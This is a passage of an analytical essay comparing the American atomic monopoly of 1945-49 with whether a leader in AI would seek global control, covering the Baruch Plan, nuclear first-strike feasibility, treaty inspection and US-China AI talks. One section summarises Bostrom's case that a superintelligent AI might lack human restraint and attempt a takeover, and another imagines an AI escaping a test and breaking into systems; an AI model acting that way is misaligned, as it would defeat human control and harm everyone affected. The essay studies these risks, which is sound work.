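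Stimson changed his mind too. In July he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government before the United States would cooperate on atomic energy. By September, when he was about to retire, he had dropped this condition. He proposed that the Soviets refrain from developing the bomb, while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs. Some officials who heard him thought he wanted to give the bomb to the Soviets. In November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly called for international control, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

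Groves was meanwhile trying to control the supply of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's output. But the trust could not control the world's poorer ores, so the United States still needed a treaty to stop other countries from building atomic bombs.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what kind of control would protect the United States. Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. They included Oppenheimer and three businessmen. Their study is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

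Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a way to ban the bomb and enforce the ban with inspectors. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they unanimously concluded that this would fail. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a legal plant. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people running it, and few good scientists would want so dreary a job. Each state would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

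The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do any research on explosives. Nations and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler. Only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, so anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

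The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, and the seizure would warn other countries, which could then take over the plants near them. The plan should therefore have prevented a surprise attack, though it would not have made building a bomb impossible.

In one part of the plan, the consultants made the technical mistake of relying too heavily on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in other material to make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process, but other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it so much.

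Barnard and colleagues accepted that the American monopoly would end in any case, and thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures to the United Nations might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. But the plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be well placed if the scheme collapsed. This may help explain why Groves, who sat on the committee, signed the letter recommending the report.

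### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he made its terms tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, set out the official American position. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later.

| Question | American plan | Soviet plan |
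|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | An international authority | Each state |
| Who checks? | The authority's own staff, with free access | A committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes violators? | The United Nations, without a veto | Each state, under its own laws |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

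Baruch kept dangerous plants under the authority's control but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, under inspection and licence. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Only the authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives, because it would have to know more about them than any government that might try to deceive it.

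Baruch added a list of crimes: possessing a bomb, possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Any of the five great powers could veto punishment under the United Nations Charter. Baruch told the delegates that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He wanted no veto in atomic cases because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

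The United States would act last, after the system was working and penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them. Baruch gave no date for any of these steps.

Gromyko wanted to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. In July, he denied that he wanted only punishment by national governments and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from New York. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed those sanctions. Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. The Dutch delegate pointed out that states had broken earlier bans on weapons, according to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*.

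### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was perhaps the hardest problem. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Baruch was asking them to disclose both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bases. If the Americans walked out after the survey, they would have learned a great deal and given up very little. The Soviet plan, by contrast, would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

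Inspection was a related problem. American officials could feel safe only if inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union. But those inspectors would also have found the factories that American bombers would need to hit in a war, and the American air force badly lacked this information. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

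The argument over the veto took up much of the summer and probably mattered less. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whether or not it had cast a veto in the UN Security Council. Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring and disputes over Iran and Turkey. On 1 July, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific.

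Stalin had already committed to building a Soviet bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and Molotov followed the talks closely, though they may not have thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approach could go no further without Soviet consent. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. According to the United Nations record, a Ukrainian delegate accused the United States on 22 June of trying to wreck the resolutions against atomic weapons. Two days later the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

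Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept junior status. Still, the American offer was a real attempt at global control by agreement, because its designers believed in it and the authority they described could have stopped the United States as well as every other country.

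### Who proposed using force?

Some people wanted the United States to prevent a Soviet bomb by threatening or waging war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was one of them, though he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. From 1945 he argued that the United States should lead a world government with a monopoly of atomic weapons and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He hoped the threat alone would persuade the Soviet Union to join.

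Accounts of what Russell said differ. A member of one audience, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, remembered him saying that America had to launch a nuclear attack before the Soviets got the bomb. After newspapers reported a speech he gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948, Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, but had said that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to Moscow. For some years he denied having supported preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he said it was entirely true that he had. His writings from the 1940s mostly support his own version, in which the attack was conditional, though such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out.

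John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, wanted to attack without waiting for an ultimatum. His best-known remark is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" *Life* magazine printed it in 1957, after his death, and dated it to 1950. By 1950 the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb, so the remark is poor evidence of what anyone advised during the monopoly.

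Zaidi and Dafoe name three generals who favoured using force while the monopoly lasted: Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. Groves came close to this view. In January 1946 he told Congress that the United States needed either an enforceable world agreement or "exclusive supremacy", and in a memorandum from about that time he wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1947 the political writer James Burnham called for subversion of the Soviet government, and air strikes if that failed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to combine the two routes to control by telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

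The government did not take up these proposals. *Newsweek* wrote in February 1950 that preventive war had until then been an "almost forbidden" subject in Congress. The administration rejected the idea most clearly later that year, during the Korean War. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

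### What the arsenal could do

The bomb counts in the table come from figures that the American government later declassified.

| Year | American bombs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrendered, and many bomb scientists went home |
| 1946 | 9 | Baruch presented his plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Truman learned how few bombs he had |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin |
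| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb |

Other counts differ slightly, perhaps because some include bombs that lacked parts. Zaidi and Dafoe give about seven for January 1946. Secrecy kept the true figure from the officers who would have had to use the weapons, and a war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs.

The bombs were also slow to prepare. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The civilians who knew how to do it were leaving Los Alamos, and the army's own teams were not ready until late 1947. Each bomb weighed about 4.5 tonnes, and crews had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it in. Until the end of 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one, all in one group in New Mexico. In January 1949 LeMay, who had just taken over the bomber force, ordered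 a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as ordered.

Crews flying to the Soviet Union would have had worse information than they had about Ohio. Planners relied heavily on German air force photographs from the war, which could not show anything built since. They did not know where all the Soviet atomic plants were, so they could not have been sure of stopping the Soviet bomb program.

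The Soviet Union could also retaliate without atomic weapons. It had cut its army from about 500 divisions to 175, but the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the European mainland. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun Western Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that such a war would probably have killed millions of Soviets and at least hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, though they admit these figures are crude. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that many of the 175 divisions were well below full strength, but American officials had to act on what they believed at the time.

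In May 1949, a joint military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined the planned air offensive, which called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. Even if every bomb reached its target, the committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40% and kill about 2.7 million people, roughly a tenth of Soviet losses in the war with Germany. The committee did not think this would make the Soviet government surrender or stop its armies from advancing. The finding was partly political, because the air force and the navy were then fighting over money and the navy wanted to show that atomic bombing could not win a war. It was still the most careful official estimate made before the Soviet test.

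Most Americans did not want another war. They wanted their soldiers home, and in January 1946 soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent back faster. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack was against American principles. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Lilienthal recorded him saying that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children.

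The monopoly gave the United States some security. In 1947 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, called the years before a rival could attack America with atomic weapons "our years of opportunity". He wanted to spend money on rebuilding Europe's economy instead of on a larger army, and thought the bomb made this safe. The monopoly was much less useful for getting the Soviets to do what America wanted. They did not leave Eastern Europe, and they blockaded Berlin although they had no bomb. The Americans responded by moving 60 bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic weapon. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

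### How much of the window was left?

The date when the United States had 133 bombs gives a rough value for U, the time it needed to turn the bomb into usable power. If the declassified counts are for the middle of each year and the arsenal grew evenly, the 133rd bomb was ready in about March 1949. If they are for the end of each year, it was ready in about September:

U = 3.7 to 4.2 years, and the window = 4.1 years

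The United States therefore had either about five months to spare before its monopoly ended or none. If the Harmon committee was right that 133 bombs were not enough to win, building a large enough arsenal would have taken longer than the monopoly lasted.

But the government could have built its arsenal faster. On 30 July 1945 Groves told General Marshall to expect three or four bombs in September, about the same number in October, at least five in November and seven in December. That would have made about 19 by the end of the year, but the actual number was two. At seven a month through 1946, the total would have passed 100 almost three years before the Soviet test. Groves may have been too optimistic, since the reactors that made the plutonium soon developed faults. But production was no longer urgent after Japan surrendered, and the slow growth of the arsenal was partly a choice.

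### Did the United States have a decisive advantage?

Those who think the United States could have used its monopoly to gain global control, but chose not to, can point out that the Soviet Union had no bomb and could not seriously attack the American mainland. The United States could have gone on making bombs and dropping them for years. Truman's scruples and the silence in Congress suggest that more than a shortage of weapons restrained American leaders.

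The evidence from the arsenal favours the other reading. To gain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, the United States would have had to defeat the Soviet Union, protect or retake Western Europe, and then keep enough control over an enormous country to prevent a new challenge from there. In 1946 it had nine bombs and its army was demobilising. By 1949 it had many more bombs, but its own planners did not expect them to force a Soviet surrender.

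The United States probably never had a decisive advantage, but it might have been able to build one. If it had kept up wartime production, trained more crews and kept its army in Europe, it would have been far stronger by 1947. We can't know whether it would have won a war, or what would have been left of Europe if it had. American leaders did not seriously pursue such an advantage, so their restraint came earlier than the first reading implies, when they let the arsenal stay small.

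The case shows that a state can hold a monopoly on a working weapon for years without gaining control over a determined rival. It is weaker evidence about technologies that a leader could put to use in months, because the delay in building bombs and bombers explains so much of what happened. It is also weak evidence about how a leader behaves when it knows its lead is about to end. One of the main American war plans assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, so in the summer of 1949 hardly anyone in Washington thought they were facing a last chance.

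## Would a leader in AI seek global control, and could it get it?

The American government says it wants to keep its lead in AI, but it has not said it wants to stop every other country from developing the technology. To stop them, it would have to overcome the nuclear weapons of China and Russia or persuade both countries to accept inspectors in their data centres, and neither looked likely in December 2026.

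### The argument from a lead to global control

The argument that a leader would try anyway is that it expects its rivals to catch up and fears what they would do with the technology. It may never again be as strong compared with them as it is now, so it tries to stop them while it can. The same reasoning lies behind a preventive attack, but here the leader would aim to stop every rival permanently.

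The argument holds only if all four steps are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is invented, but the same calculation applies to any argument of this kind, so several plausible steps can quickly add up to a doubtful conclusion.

It is reasonable to expect rivals to catch up, since most measurements put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind. American officials also fear those models. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 20 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called them "dangerous" and President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) But fear alone has seldom led a government to act. In the 1960s Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than almost anything else, and the United States still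 let China build one.

To deliberately use its lead before it disappears, a leader must also know roughly when the lead will end. American planners in 1949 did not know this. Officials who follow AI get new measurements every few months, so they would be less surprised and more likely to decide to use the lead in time than those planners were.

The last step, from leading in AI to seeking global control, is the weakest, because a leader has other choices. It can try to stay ahead, build defences, or make a deal while it still has something to offer. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, as saying in December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and a favourable balance of power in Asia, and was not attempting regime change. Officials would be expected to say such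 things before a summit, and they might want more if they had much better AI.

The steps also conflict. The leader has the most reason to hurry when a rival is only a few months behind, but that rival is also strong enough to resist. It would be easier to stop a rival ten years behind, but the leader would have little reason to try. The argument works best if the leader suddenly pulls far ahead, perhaps through automated AI research, and expects its rivals to follow soon.

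### Why a government might hold back when an AI would not

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton, meaning a single world authority. He gave several reasons why people might not do so.

Governments usually value what they have more than what they might gain. Few would risk all their territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, although they would have the same amount on average either way. Leaders may also stop when they have enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, as Truman did when he rejected preventive war. They are often unsure whether their advantage is decisive, and a takeover could kill a great many people.

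A group that seizes power also has to worry about its own members. In Bostrom's example, 60 people out of 100 are strong enough to take over and exclude the other 40. But 35 of those 60 could then exclude the remaining 25, and so on, so anyone invited to join the plot has reason to wonder whether they will be excluded later.

Bostrom thought these restraints might be much weaker for a superintelligent AI. It might have a goal that more resources would always serve, in which case it would take the gamble for a tenfold gain as soon as its chance of winning rose above 10%. Its copies could share its goal, so it would not fear a plot among them. It could judge its chances better than a government could, and its advantage might be so large that a takeover would require little of it.

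The answer depends on what kind of AI developers build. Bostrom wrote years before today's language models, which learn mostly from human writing and do not obviously try to maximise anything. His reasons for expecting humans to show restraint also apply less to a government staffed mostly by loyal AI systems, because its leader would not need to fear a faction among them.

### What people have proposed

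Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to reach superintelligence first and then offer terms to its rivals. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI research accelerated sharply.

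He considers a treaty before then "fanciful". He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by secretly building more. But a state that broke an AI treaty might gain a permanent advantage within months. So he wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and use some of that time to make AI safe. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. China would have to accept rules against the spread of superintelligence, backed by American power, which would amount to global control.

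The plan is most dangerous just before the offer. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes while rivals can still stop the leader from pulling away. China would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce, because a state with complete military superiority can interfere whenever it likes. Aschenbrenner compares his plan with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says depend on American military power. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when both had large nuclear arsenals, so it is a better precedent for a deal between rivals than for terms set by a winner.

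Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a gentler version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by growing quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently held the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

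By September 2026 he was more worried about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first. The two essays are compatible if, as Aschenbrenner also argues, a secure lead gives the leader time to slow down. But a rival has little reason to slow down too if the leader intends to stay ahead forever.

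China's government proposes cooperation without an American-led bloc. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a larger role for developing countries and an international body within the United Nations framework. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off supplies. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. El Balad News reported that China later agreed a joint statement with the Netherlands, the home of the chip-machine maker ASML, supporting a UN role in governing military AI. China is behind and short of chips, so it naturally wants open trade. None of its proposals would create an authority that could stop China's work on AI.

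Other people reject the idea that AI will give anyone such an advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments take a long time to adopt new methods. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse than try to stop AI from spreading, because they fear that stopping it would concentrate power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states have gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first, and that spreading them takes many ordinary engineers.

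If they are right, a leader gains little by stopping its rivals, and the rivals have less to fear from the leader. Their view is more convincing for factories and armies than for hacking, since a model that can break into computers is useful to an attacker as soon as it is finished.

### What would a leader have to do about nuclear weapons?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but China and Russia have many. A state that led in AI and wanted to impose its will on either would first have to remove that country's ability to retaliate.

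The attacker would have to deal with missiles in underground silos, bombers at their bases, missiles on lorries, and submarines at sea. The positions of silos and bases are known, but lorries can leave their garages and hide in a crisis, and submarines can hide all the time. China has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each, so if one submarine escaped with a full load, at least 12 warheads would survive.

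The attacker could also try to disable the radars, satellites, computers and radios through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Missile defences would have to stop any missiles the other side still managed to launch.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will soon let a state attack a nuclear rival without suffering retaliation. They accept that AI could help to find submarines and mobile missiles, attack command systems and guide interceptors. But the sea is vast and noisy, and better software can't find a submarine that no sensor has picked up. States can protect mobile missiles with decoys, tunnels and camouflage. They also build spare command links and can arrange in advance for retaliation if their leaders die. Missile defence remains difficult and costly because an attacker can add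 warheads and decoys. A state striking first would also have to be almost certain of success in an operation it could never rehearse in full.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI could make known technology so much cheaper that a counterforce strike, which targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, becomes feasible. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI does most programming and much engineering design but is not necessarily superintelligent. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt the strike.

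The best opportunity would be a surprise attack in peacetime. The rival's mobile missiles would be in their garages and most of its submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast, or from orbit, could arrive in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need more than fifteen to assess a warning and order retaliation. Cheap production might then supply thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

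Finding the targets has some precedent. Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983 that suggested new missiles might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. American forces could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time, but the United States did not attack.

Both articles agree that present defences are inadequate. They disagree about whether a leader could build better ones faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale thinks the side with better AI would improve its weapons faster. But the rival has the easier task, because it needs only a few warheads to get through. It could keep more submarines at sea and more lorries on the move long before it could counter every new weapon. It would probably also have some warning, since 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be several times the number of satellites working in 2025, though Pimpale suggests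 that the leader might disguise an orbital weapon as, for example, a data centre.

### What would survive a first strike?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the military stockpiles of China and Russia held about 600 and 4,300 nuclear warheads, respectively, in January 2025. China has been building more. The Pentagon's 2025 assessment projected that it would have 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

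| Arsenal | Warheads | Left if a strike destroys 95% | Left if it destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2025 | 600 | 30 | 6 |
| China, projected for 2030 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Russia, January 2025 | 4,300 | 215 | 43 |

Suppose the United States attacked the Chinese arsenal of January 2025 and destroyed 95% of it. China then launched the remaining 30 warheads. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired one at every warhead and a second at 14 of them, the average number to get through would be

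16 × 0.45 + 14 × 0.45² ≈ 10

That could mean ten destroyed cities. With six interceptors for each warhead, or 180 in all, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one warhead got through. This calculation assumes that each interceptor works or fails independently of the others and that China uses no decoys. But China seems to keep most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so a surprise attack might leave fewer than 30 ready to fire.

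An average of 95% destroyed is also consistent with a much worse gamble. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying everything and a 5% chance that China detected the attack in time and launched all 600 warheads, the average number of surviving warheads would still be 30, but a cautious government would look mainly at the 5% chance of full retaliation.

Even a small arsenal seems to make governments careful. North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025, by the same institute's estimate, and the United States has not attacked it. Its conventional artillery, which can reach Seoul, also deters an attack.

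Time is a further obstacle. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare the strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. This period, U in the first section's timeline, is longer than the 16-month lag in the earlier example, where the leader's research ran twice as fast as its rival's for a year. The leader would need to accelerate its research much more than that, or its rival would have to see the preparations and not respond.

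I think the doubters have the better case for the next several years. Neither side can say much about what a superintelligence might invent. A government could also start a war because it wrongly believed that its own AI, or a rival's, had solved the problem.

### Imposed control and agreed control

A leader could seek global control in several ways, and not all of them involve war.

| Route | What the leader needs | What rivals get | Main weakness |
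|---|---|---|---|
| Force | A nearly perfect first strike | Nothing | A few surviving warheads |
| Cutting off chips | Control of the factories and machines | Nothing, or limited sales | Rivals learn to make their own |
| Terms from a winner | A lead that rivals accept as final | Shared benefits and a promise | Nobody can enforce the promise |
| Treaty between rivals | Confidence that inspectors would catch cheats | The same limits on the leader | Inspectors may expose secrets |

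Only the treaty limits the leader as well as its rivals. The leader would have to give up its advantage, as the United States eventually would have under the Baruch Plan, but rivals would have more reason to comply.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, while people could keep using existing AI.

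The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, requires monitoring of runs above 10²², and limits further training of an existing model to 10²³. Members would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Better methods would let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

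A rough calculation shows why the registration limit is so low. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so

time to reach the ban = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit on calculations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about three days, and one with 100,000 about seven hours. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a state might be able to hide either site. A single run just over the limit would not produce a superintelligence, since Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 38 times as many calculations in 2024 and was not one. But the limit would have little effect unless inspectors could find nearly all the chips.

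A technical body would do the monitoring, but the member states would enforce the rules. They could impose sanctions, sabotage a forbidden project and, as a last resort, use force. Such enforcement might work against a small country, but the United States and China could deter it with nuclear weapons, as they could any other attack. The agreement therefore depends on both of them continuing to want it. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

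A few politicians want something similar. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior AI. Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

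### Inspection and secrecy

An arms control treaty needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that would help a rival in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this conflict prevents many agreements that would otherwise benefit both sides. States can agree only if inspection can reassure one side without exposing too much of the other.

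Suppose a state will sign only if inspectors would have at least an 80% chance of catching a cheat, and each visit has a 10% chance of doing so. After n visits the chance is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Sixteen visits are enough. But if the other state thinks more than 12 would reveal too much, the two states can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer one. If better equipment raised the chance per visit to 20%, eight visits would be enough and both could sign. These numbers are invented, but they show why a more precise inspection method can matter more than goodwill.

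In the 1990s, Iraq's government feared that UN inspectors would help its enemies find and attack its leaders, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Iraq. American demands for access in 1946 raised the same fear in Moscow.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the conflict depends on how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Agreements are hardest when both conditions hold, which they call a "dead zone".

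AI seems to be in or near that zone. The same model can write a company's software and plan a cyberattack, and the same data centre can serve customers and train the next system. An inspector who examined the code closely enough to tell what a model was for might also learn how to build it. Careless inspection could also let someone copy the model weights, which would end the leader's advantage.

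Inspectors may be able to check compliance while learning less about what they inspect. In the 1990s American, Russian and IAEA experts began designing devices that would measure a nuclear warhead behind a screen and show only a green or red light. The governments never used them, but similar devices could report how much training a group of chips had done without revealing the model. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment. The method also suits a limit on computing power much better than a ban on research, which leaves fewer physical traces.

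### US–China talks in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing much less than a treaty. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first official AI dialogue under their trade talks in September, according to Wallstreetcn. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "SI" instead of "AI".

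The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped from a test and broke into other systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. But the governments had not publicly defined an incident or said who would answer a call. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the next round should settle what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly. The channel was probably easier to agree on than any limit because it needs no inspectors.

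Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds broader, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

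United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also made clear that the race would continue. On 16 November the US government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to chips, including rented ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident of the American lead. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

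Nuclear talks have made a similarly modest start. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. If China came to fear that American AI could find its submarines, it would have a strong reason to build more warheads instead of limiting them. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
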